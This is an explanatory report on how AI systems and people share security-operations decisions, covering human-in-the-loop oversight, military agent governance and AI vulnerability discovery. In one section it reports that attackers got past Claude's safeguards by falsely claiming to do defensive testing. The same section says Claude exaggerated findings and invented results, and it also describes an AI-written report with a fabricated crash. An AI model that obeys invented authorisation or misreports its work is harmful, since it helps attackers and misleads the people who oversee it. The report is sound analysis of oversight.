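# AI and human decisions in security operations: what current systems can and cannot be trusted to decide

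## The decisions that make up security work

Security operations is the daily work of finding weaknesses and attacks in computer systems and responding to them. In most large organisations, a dedicated team called the security operations centre does this work. These teams now give much of it to AI systems. Some of these systems only answer questions, while others, called AI agents, use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. People usually still decide whether to break into a system or change one that is in use. Whether this division of decisions is right depends on which decisions the work involves and what each requires.

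### What a security operations centre does

MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit research company, describes the work as monitoring for attacks, detecting and analysing them, responding, and recovering. Security teams work from an enormous number of records of occurrences such as logins, network connections and software updates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose publications supply much of the field's vocabulary, calls each such occurrence an event in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It reserves "incident" for an event that endangers, or is about to endanger, a system or its information without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules.

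An alert is an automatic notice that some activity may be an attack. Triage means deciding which alerts are real and which are urgent. Nobody can read every event, so software filters them first, and did so long before language models existed. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes early centres that matched logs against fixed rules and the signatures of known attacks.

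The centre also looks for weaknesses before anyone attacks. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability against a system. A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a flaw or adds a function.

### Defence, testing and attack

Defenders, hired testers and military attackers can all send the same exploit to the same kind of server. They differ in who owns the server and who gave permission.

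Defensive work protects one's own systems. *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report on the Defense Department by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes routine security, which guards against threats in general, from defensive operations, which respond to an active or imminent threat. Closing a router port that an intruder is using is a defensive operation. In the same report, offensive operations "project power in and through cyberspace" and may include unauthorised access to an adversary's networks. They need state authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites a US statute under which the Defense Department may conduct them to defend the country "upon direction by the President", subject to the law of armed conflict.

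In a penetration test, testers use attackers' methods on an organisation's systems, with its permission, to help defend them. Both sides first agree on rules of engagement, which NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints for the test. These rules may forbid certain tools or limit the test to certain hours. The guide also tells testers to verify that the internet addresses on their list belong to the client. It rates the risk of such tests as high because they use real exploits on live systems.

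Independent researchers who probe a stranger's system do not fit neatly into any of these descriptions. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. The policy protects researchers from that charge but does not give them the owner's permission.

### Seven decisions

Security work of any kind passes through roughly the same chain:

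1. Find a possible flaw or attack.
2. Confirm that it is real.
3. Rate how serious it is.
4. Choose a response.
5. Authorise the response.
6. Carry it out.
7. Answer for the result.

Suppose a hospital server passes laboratory results to the wards, and staff look up a patient by typing a number into a search page. An AI system reads the server's source code and finds that the page copies whatever the user types straight into a database query. Someone who typed database commands instead of a number might be able to read or alter other patients' results. Finding this flaw requires the code and knowledge of what such flaws usually look like. The hospital also needs an inventory to know which of its machines run the faulty version.

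The flaw may still not be exploitable. Another program in front of the server might strip out database commands before they arrive. According to NIST, a scanner checks only for the possible existence of a vulnerability, whereas a penetration test exploits the vulnerability to confirm it. The hospital could run a penetration test on a copy of the server filled with imaginary patients, but copies usually differ from the original in some way, so the test can miss a flaw that the live server has. Attacking the live server would give a more reliable answer, but it needs its own authorisation because it is an action on a live system. The decisions therefore follow a less strict order than the list suggests.

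Rating the flaw is partly a technical matter and partly a medical one. Technically, it matters a great deal whether anyone on the internet can reach the search page or only the computers on the wards can, and whether the commands can change results or only display them. Medically, a false potassium reading could lead a doctor to give a dangerous treatment, while the same flaw in the canteen's ordering system would be a nuisance. Nelson and colleagues suggest a similar mixture of factors for rating incidents, including how critical the machine is, how the incident affects functions and data, who the attacker seems to be, and how easily the organisation can recover.

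NIST's 2022 guide to patch management gives four options for the response. The hospital can accept the risk and rely on the protections it already has. It can mitigate the risk by patching the software or blocking access to the page from outside. It can transfer some of the risk, for instance to an insurer. Or it can avoid the risk by switching the search page off. Only a patch or a newer version removes the flaw and keeps the function, but patching might require a restart that stops results from reaching the wards for twenty minutes. The manufacturer may also insist on a delay. NIST notes that software with implications for human safety can need extensive testing and certification before it is patched, and that customers who go ahead on their own may void their warranty. So the choice depends on when the laboratory is quiet, how long the wards can manage by telephone, and what the contract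 permits. It also depends on how much else would suffer if the choice proved wrong (the blast radius) and how quickly staff could undo it (its reversibility).

An analyst may be right that a server should go offline but lack the authority to disconnect it. Nelson and colleagues expect an organisation's policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may reserve decisions about critical services for themselves. MITRE recommends a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out the security operations centre's scope and authority. If an outside company runs the centre, its contract may limit what it can switch off.

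Technical facts matter again when an engineer carries out the decision. The engineer checks that the patch is authentic, installs it, restarts the server and verifies that the change has taken effect. Patches sometimes alter security settings and create a new vulnerability while fixing the old one, so the engineer also needs a working backup and a way to reverse the installation.

Finally, someone has to answer for what happened. Perhaps a doctor acted on an old result during the restart, or staff find in the logs that an intruder had used the flaw a month earlier. The hospital must then work out whom the law requires it to notify, and show who made each decision and on what evidence. Nelson and colleagues place accountability for cybersecurity risk with the organisation's leadership. An AI system cannot bear the consequences of these decisions, even if it writes the record of them. Human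 Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes the same point about weapons that choose their own targets, arguing that a robot that committed a crime "would not be punishable".

An attack in progress requires the same decisions, but faster. If an alert shows a radiologist's account logging in from abroad at three in the morning, the analyst has to find out whether the radiologist is at a conference and what the account can open, then decide whether to disable it. If someone has broken in, the team could also leave the intruder alone for a while to collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to discuss that with their lawyers first, since the intruder may use the delay to reach other systems.

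### Technical facts and knowledge of the organisation

MITRE names five things a centre must understand: the organisation's mission, its legal environment, its technology and data, the habits of its users, and the threats it faces. Finding and confirming a flaw mostly requires knowledge of the technology, while choosing and authorising a response depends heavily on the mission and the law. But rating severity requires both kinds of knowledge, and even confirming the radiologist's alert depends on knowing how the radiologist normally works.

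An AI system with the source code and a test copy may have nearly everything it needs to decide whether the search page is vulnerable. To decide how to respond, it also needs facts that aren't in the code, such as that surgeons are doing a transplant tonight or that the head of IT has no authority over the laboratory. The hospital could give the system such facts, and a good charter contains some of them, but others have probably never been written down. When a system proposes a bad response, the cause may therefore be poor reasoning or missing information, and a more capable model would help only with poor reasoning.

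### Counting the errors

A false positive is a flaw or attack that the system reports but that is not there. A false negative is a real one that it misses. Suppose that the AI system examines 10,000 functions (small units of program code) across the hospital's software, and that 100 of them contain a real flaw:

| | Real flaw | No flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 80 | 120 (false positives) | 200 |
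| Not reported | 20 (false negatives) | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In vulnerability reports, the true positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that prove real. If a system finds 80 of the 100 real flaws in some code but files 200 reports, and reviewers check them all, the rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Statisticians call this figure precision and use "true positive rate" for the share of real flaws that the system catches, which here is 80%. A vendor could advertise either 40% or 80% as its true positive rate.

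The true positive rate also depends on the base rate, which is how common real flaws are in the code examined. If only 10 of the 10,000 functions had a flaw, and the system caught the same share of real flaws and raised false alarms on the same share of sound code, it would report 8 real flaws and about 121 false ones, and its true positive rate would fall to about 6%. Alerts have this problem badly, but its size is uncertain. Citing earlier work, Mohsin and colleagues put the share of false alerts at up to 80% in one passage and up to 99% in another.

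### Where the person stands

People usually describe a human's role in these decisions as in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch defines the terms for weapons: the human is in the loop if the weapon needs a human command, on the loop if an overseer can override it, and out of the loop if it operates with no human input. Asking what happens if the person does nothing is enough to sort most cases.

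With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and the person has no chance to intervene.

The test is useful because descriptions of the same machine can conflict. Human Rights Watch quotes a US Army publication in which an operator "certif[ies] the target" before an automatic gun, the C-RAM, shoots down an incoming shell, which suggests a human in the loop. The same report quotes Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who says the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it. If Singer is right, the gun fires when the operator does nothing, so the human is on the loop at most. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as effectively out of the loop when supervision is that limited. The US Defense Department draws the line elsewhere,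 using the term "autonomous weapon system" for weapons both with and without a supervisor (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

In security operations one system can occupy all three positions in a single night. The hospital might arrange matters like this:

| Decision | If nobody does anything | Human's position |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | The system scans the code and files its report | Out of the loop |
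| Confirm it on a test copy | The system runs the exploit | Out of the loop |
| Confirm it on the live server | No test takes place | In the loop |
| Rate it | The system's rating stands after a day | On the loop |
| Choose and authorise a response | The server stays as it is | In the loop |
| Install the approved patch | Installation proceeds while an engineer watches | On the loop |

The table leaves out who answers for the result because the hospital's leaders are accountable under every arrangement. The answer to "Is there a human in the loop?" varies by row, and it is "yes" for only about two of them.

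Scales that give a whole product one level of autonomy don't show which decisions need human approval. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a framework for working with AI security tools, presents six levels adapted from those for self-driving cars. At Level 4, a system handles the complete security assessment with minimal intervention but still requires human oversight. A buyer can't learn from this description whether the system waits for approval before running an exploit. Mohsin and colleagues give more detail by varying the level of autonomy with the complexity and risk of each task, but even a level for each task doesn't specify what happens when the analyst is unavailable.

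A person who is not in the loop for a particular action may still have authorised it by approving that class of actions in advance. For example, Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security software quarantine malicious programs or isolate an infected machine automatically, while incident handlers keep the ability to act manually. When a person must approve each action, waiting for that approval is also a decision, because according to NIST an organisation accepts the risk of its software by default. While the approval request sits unread, the search page remains open to anyone who can reach it. A system's reliance threshold, meaning how reliable it must be before it is better to let it proceed, depends partly on how much harm the wait could do.

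## Where people keep the decision to exploit or act

An approval can cover one exploit against one server, a whole operation, or a type of task that an agent then repeats hundreds of times without further approval. Organisations tend to call all three human oversight, and some call them all "human in the loop", although the person decides far more in some cases than in others.

### Agents at US Army Cyber Command

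US Army Cyber Command operates, defends and attacks computer networks for the Army. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten civilians and service members who build AI agents for the command. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, revealed the group at a conference in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

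The task force models its agents on human jobs, including developers, data engineers, host analysts (who examine individual computers for signs of intrusion) and exploitation analysts. Eubank said the task force trains the agents to the same standard as people. Some agents play the attacker in tests. The command also has 17 agentic teams, or "mission elements", that search the Defense Department's network every day.

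Staff meet daily to set limits on what the agents may do. For each risk, they ask whether a person or an agent should be responsible, and so far it has always been a person. Eubank said the command had not yet let any agent "assume risk" on its own behalf.

*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reported that by October the command also had a governance board. Personnel watch an agent perform a routine task, and the board then decides whether the agent may do it unsupervised. Each team of agents checks in with a human team every day. Eubank described all current work as human-in-the-loop.

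These people are deciding on limits, types of task and who answers for mistakes, which is different from approving a particular action. If an agent searches the network all day and reports in the evening, it searches without waiting for approval, so the human is on the loop for the searching. Eubank may well mean that agents wait for approval before they change or attack a system, but neither article specifies which actions have to wait.

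The agents' speed also limits what people can review in a daily check-in. Ceder reports Eubank's example of an agent that did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that pace, each check-in would cover about three months of a person's work. Eubank presumably picked a striking case, but nobody could go through that much work step by step in a daily meeting. The human team can instead look at results, ask about anything odd and tighten the limits.

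Practice elsewhere in the military may differ. US Cyber Command, the joint command that includes the Army's cyber command, is testing several levels of oversight. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, then its chief AI officer, told Axios that the command would never release a "human-out-of-the-loop tool" (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). The command's budget request for one AI programme rose from $5 million to $138 million in a year, but Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026) found pilot projects scattered across the organisation. One official said everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing. Some of these pilots may therefore not follow the policy Novotny described.

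### Stanton's condition

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton heads the Pentagon's cyber defence command and is responsible for the network that the Army's agents search. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* reports that in September 2026 he required anyone who wants to run an agent on that network to know what the agent is doing. For Stanton, that includes being able to code and understanding how computers on a network communicate.

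Stanton's reason is that a soldier under fire may be using a radio that depends on the network. If an agent changes a setting in a way Stanton does not understand, it might cut that soldier off, even if the change makes sense as network maintenance. As with the hospital's transplant, the agent may lack information about what the organisation is doing.

Eubank's statement is about who is accountable for an agent, whereas Stanton's condition is about what the operator knows. An operator who approved every change an agent made without understanding any of them would not meet Stanton's condition.

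It is less clear how much understanding would be enough. If Stanton wants operators to know about each change before the agent makes it, they might as well approve each change. If operators only need to know what kinds of change an agent can make and what effects they might have, they could study the agent beforehand and then let it run. The radio example suggests the stricter reading. But the looser reading fits better with Stanton's claim that the military must automate cyber work, and with the proposal to forecast an agent's effects on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network.

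A rehearsal of this kind would show operators how an agent built on a language model tends to behave, but the agent could still surprise them because it may respond differently if the same situation recurs.

### What the operators approved in the 2025 espionage campaign

The best public record of people approving an AI system's attacks comes from a criminal campaign. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators invented an authorisation by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing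 defensive testing.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few points:

| Stage | What the AI did before the review | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Which organisation to attack |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw and checked that an exploit worked, as part of 1 to 4 hours' work | Whether to use the exploit (2 to 10 minutes) |
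| Going further | Collected stolen login details and tested where they worked | Whether to enter particularly sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted, sorted and summarised data (2 to 6 hours) | Which data to take in the end (5 to 20 minutes) |

The operators spent between about 1% and 17% as much time reviewing as the AI spent working, which is how a few people could run so many attacks. At the midpoints of Anthropic's ranges for breaking in, an operator would spend six minutes reviewing two and a half hours of AI work, and could keep about 25 such jobs going at once.

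A review this short can be a real decision rather than a formality if the operator has little left to find out. These operators had chosen the targets themselves, knew why they wanted to get in, and weren't going to worry about the harm to the victim, so ten minutes was plenty of time to say yes or no.

Two minutes is not enough time to check hours of the AI's technical work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to validate every result carefully. They must have done the checking at some other time or waited to see which attempts failed. An attacker can wait because a stolen password that doesn't work does them little harm.

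So the approval was probably a real decision about whether to attack, but close to a formality as a check on whether the AI was right. The number of requests the operators refused would be better evidence than the minutes they spent on review. If Claude often exaggerated and the operators approved nearly everything, their reviews were not catching the exaggerations. Anthropic does not report how many requests they refused, and it could see only what the operators did with Claude, so the review times leave out any discussion they had elsewhere.

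A hospital could not approve a test on its live laboratory server the same way. If the report is wrong or the timing is bad, results stop reaching the wards. Whoever approves the test needs to know that the server belongs to the hospital, that the laboratory is quiet and that an engineer can restore the system. Colleagues can establish most of this in advance, so the approver may need only ten minutes for a decision that might otherwise take more than an hour.

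The point at which a person approves an action matters as much as how long the approval takes. In Anthropic's example of data theft, the AI had already downloaded the results and created an account for getting back in before an operator reviewed anything. The operator could still choose what to take, but could no longer prevent the intrusion into the database. In Anthropic's overview, people authorise the use of stolen login details. In its stage-by-stage account, the AI tries those details across many systems by itself, and people approve access only to particularly sensitive ones. These are very different arrangements, but "a human approved the use of credentials" could describe either.

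### Rules for military and government operations

The US military's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets does not cover cyber operations. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" in its opening section.

A self-guided drone covered by Directive 3000.09 must let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who tries to defeat it. If it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Unless the weapon is in one of a few exempt categories, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive requires none of this for an agent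 that attacks computers.

Even if the directive did cover cyber operations, nobody would have to approve each exploit. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive never required a human in the loop. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In 2016, US diplomats called the phrase deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment varies with the circumstances. The article adds that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out many steps would fit among the directive's categories. Applying the directive to cyber operations would add a review of the system by senior officials before anyone uses it.

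In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum includes no request to end the cyber exclusion, but the deadline fell by the end of September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

Despite the exclusion, military hackers still need state authority for offensive operations and must respect the law of armed conflict. Novotny told Axios that existing military rules deal with the danger that an AI system might hit a hospital or a school. As Novotny describes it, people know beforehand what the military must not attack, and then make sure the model follows their instructions. In this account, people exercise much of their judgement while preparing and testing the model, before any particular attack.

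The government has stricter rules for private companies that attack criminals on its behalf. The White House's August 2026 memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, creates a programme in which vetted companies may break into the systems of foreign criminal groups. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it at once.

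An official must sign off on each operation, but a single operation may involve thousands of steps. The memorandum has no separate rule for AI agents, so how much the officials decide depends on how closely the proposal describes what will happen. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* criticises the memorandum for lacking details that will determine whether the programme succeeds.

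In *Fighting AI with AI*, Roberto Baldoni (2026) argues that the limits on defensive action should depend on whose system is affected. He wants governments to approve some measures in advance, such as revoking access or isolating a machine, because defenders may have no time to ask. These measures should be narrow and reversible, and companies should take them only on systems they control. Entering an adversary's or another country's systems should always need government authorisation. This is a sensible starting point, though Stanton's radio shows that a change to one's own network can also be dangerous, and a connection that is easy to restore may still be cut when it is most needed.

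### Keeping a vulnerability secret

Sometimes a government finds a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. If officials tell the maker, everyone can get a patch. If they keep quiet, the government's spies can use the flaw, but so can anyone else who finds it.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or exploit it. "Equities" are the interests of different agencies. The process's charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, became public in 2017. It favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

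The process starts when an agency submits a flaw and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies with an interest then have five business days to state their position, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. A board of agency representatives makes the final decision, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which itself breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence, runs the secretariat (Inside Privacy, *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*). The board includes the CIA, the FBI, the Commerce Department and Homeland Security, and if it votes to disclose, the maker is told within seven business days when possible (EPIC, *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws*, 2017). If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the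 case every year, according to International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*.

The board decides whether to keep a flaw secret, and an attack that uses the flaw needs separate authorisation. An AI system might find the flaw and draft the agency's recommendation without changing who makes either decision.

It could change how carefully they decide, though. Stanton said in September 2026 that the number of zero-days had grown tenfold. If the board used to consider 100 flaws a year, an invented figure, and its caseload grew as fast, it would now have 1,000, or about four every working day, plus the annual reviews of everything it had kept. The government may not find flaws at the same rate as everyone else, but a board with four cases a day would be under pressure to approve recommendations without much discussion. In its proposals on AI and vulnerabilities, the security company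 Rapid7 has called for the process to be updated.

### GAO's options for consequential actions

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) sets out 16 non-binding policy options, which GAO calls a menu for policymakers. One is to require human authorisation for "consequential AI-initiated cybersecurity actions". Another is to restrict the use of autonomous AI, and of AI whose output can vary for the same input, in consequential functions until it is certified.

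Human authorisation requires a person to approve each consequential action for as long as the rule is in force. Under certification, experts judge the system once or periodically, and it can then act without approval for each action. A policymaker could adopt both by requiring approval for each action until a system is certified.

That arrangement might last a long time. A certifier would need criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, and GAO also found that none are widely accepted. GAO's other options include checking the output of AI security tools before and during use, and keeping a predictable fallback, such as fixed rules or manual procedures, in case the AI fails. The fallback also matters for human authorisation, because an analyst who has no other way to contain an attack will find it hard to refuse what the AI proposes.

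The effect of requiring approval for "consequential" actions also depends on what counts as consequential. Disconnecting the hospital's laboratory server surely counts, and moving one suspicious email to quarantine usually doesn't. Disabling one doctor's account could count or not, depending on whether the doctor is on duty. A rule based on types of action will therefore get some cases wrong, but if the rule depends on circumstances, a person or a system has to judge them before the request for approval goes out.

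### The argument from accountability

Most of these arrangements rest on the idea that someone has to answer for what happens. As an argument for human approval, it goes roughly like this:

1. Exploiting a system, or changing one that is in use, can seriously harm people.
2. Someone must answer for that harm, by explaining the action and bearing the consequences.
3. An AI system cannot do so.
4. A person answers for an action only if that person decided on it.
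5. Therefore, a person must decide on each such action.

The premise about harm is true of only some actions, so the argument supports approval only for consequential ones. In a hospital or an army, it is hard to dispute that someone must answer for the harm. But it may be difficult to say who. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing US law may have no clear answer when an AI company's agents hack someone. With a named approver, investigators would at least know where to start.

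An AI system's developer can pay damages, but the system itself loses nothing, like the robot in Human Rights Watch's example.

The argument is weak because people also answer for things they did not decide. Commanders answer for soldiers whose individual shots they never approved, and a hospital's leaders answer for patches they have never heard of. NSPM-11 keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable for how the government uses AI, but does not require them to approve each action. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it places that accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. In Eubank's command, people are also responsible for everything its agents do, including between check-ins. If a person can answer for the decision to let an agent act on its own, the argument shows only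 that someone must make that decision.

A defender of the argument could reply that this kind of responsibility weakens as the action departs from what the person had in mind. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the drones hunt them one by one. If the drones then break the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Responsibility could be just as unclear when an agent exceeds its authorisation. This reply is strong for new and dangerous actions, but much weaker for the five-hundredth quarantine of the same malicious program.

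In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident even when they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash.

An analyst who gets 200 approval requests in a shift would need nearly seven hours to review them at two minutes each. The analyst sees only the agent's own summary of each request, and automation bias makes it tempting to agree. If one approved request cuts off the hospital's laboratory, the log will show the analyst's name and the hospital can blame them, even though they had no realistic way to catch the bad request short of refusing them all.

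Elish's objection doesn't remove the need for accountability, but it does show that a person can't fairly be held answerable for an approval unless they had the information, time and power to say no. If the hospital can't provide those, the managers who set up the queue should answer for the mistake. They might also do better to drop the approval step, since it delays the response to attacks and makes it look as if somebody is checking. Even a hurried analyst will sometimes catch something absurd, but if the hospital keeps the step for that reason, it should describe it as a check for absurdities and not blame the analyst for other mistakes.

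Some arrangements spread the burden more fairly, so that the person at the keyboard is not the only one with something to lose. Under the August memorandum, officials have to put their approval and direction in writing, and their departments can require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. Stanton instead refuses to approve changes in name only. According to DefenseScoop, he says he cannot accept the risk of a change he doesn't understand while troops are in contact with the enemy.

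## Deciding whether a vulnerability is real and how serious it is

Officials who decide whether to approve an exploit or keep a flaw secret usually start from a report that the flaw exists. AI systems now write many of these reports. People seldom approve each step of this work because the systems can search code and test suspected flaws on a copy, without touching a live system. The officials' decisions therefore depend on how often the reports are right.

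### How a system searches for a flaw

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. To test the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet access, as described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Claude rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of Claude then worked in parallel, each on a different file, with an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

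Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with steps to reproduce it and a proof of concept (an input or small program that triggers the bug). Another copy then read the report and judged whether the bug was "real and interesting", which filtered out bugs that would affect almost nobody.

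A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

### Why a crash is better evidence than an explanation

One of the flaws Claude found was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, where the number 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so none of their slices gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so that the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of the last slice and writes data outside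 the memory it has set aside.

That explanation is correct, but a wrong one could sound just as convincing. For example, an earlier part of the program might have rejected any frame with so many slices. To rule that out by reading, an expert would have to follow the code through every step. Building the frame and playing it is much easier. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Carlini and colleagues report that when they tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, it sent 112 bugs to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were real.

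Someone still has to rerun the test, because a report can contain an invented crash. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, analyzed one such report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The AI-written report was about a function that did not exist, and it included a fake debugging session and a crash that never happened. The first attempt to reproduce an invented crash exposes it, but an invented argument can take much longer to refute. Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days.

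Many flaws don't cause a crash. If someone types a database command into the hospital's search page and gets another patient's results, the database has worked normally. A test for this flaw therefore needs a rule about who may see which results. The testers could add a fictional patient with a unique result to the test copy. If they can then retrieve that result from an account that shouldn't have access to it, the flaw is real.

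Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that an attacker can reach a bug, but the attacker may not be able to do much with it. Carlini and colleagues, for example, thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Cheng and colleagues also report results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 patched vulnerabilities in the engine Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Every model could trigger the bugs. With the standard set-up, only Mythos Preview went on to run code of its own choosing, which it did for 21 of the 41. A program graded the attempts, so no person or AI judge had to decide whether an exploit had worked.

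The same result is a reason not to dismiss a bug just because a model failed to exploit it. Anyone who had tried only the older models would have found no working exploit for those 21 bugs and might have called them harmless.

### Anthropic's disclosure figures

The largest public record of AI-found vulnerabilities is the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks what Claude models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The people who look after such software are its maintainers. On 2 November 2026 the figures were:

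| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic had six security firms reproduce candidates, decide which were real and rate their severity. Their reviews gave a true positive rate of 94.2%.

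This is a very good result, but the firms reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. If none of the other 31,590 were real, the rate for all candidates would be 16%, and if they all were, it would be 99%. We can't tell from the reviewed findings where in that range the true figure lies, because Anthropic sends the most severe-looking findings for review first. In May, Claude had rated 27% of candidates high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which described the first weeks of the programme that gave partners access to Mythos Preview. Such findings made up about nine in ten of the 1,900 that firms had reviewed by then, a total given in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The software company Echo, which compiled those figures, warned that the true positive rate might describe only the best candidates. But the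 reviewed findings could also be less likely to be real than the rest, since a finding may look severe because Claude exaggerated it.

Anthropic's "valid" findings also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because users can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic says this is because the firms review a finding before the maintainer has seen it. It considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

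Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings by November. The other 88% may still be real, since many maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic said in May that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, against about 1,650 duplicates, and questions how the true positive rate could have risen. VulnCheck treats the duplicates as flaws that someone else found first, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Such duplicates don't make a finding false, but they do mean that Claude found fewer separate flaws than the number of candidates suggests.

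Nearly two thirds of the reports, 3,225 of 5,087, went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. In April, Carlini and colleagues had said that contractors validated every report before it went out, but that this rule might eventually have to be relaxed. Some maintainers have asked for unchecked findings. In October Anthropic also introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). When a report arrives unchecked, the maintainer has to check it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* requires a security engineer to review every disclosure that starts with an automated system.

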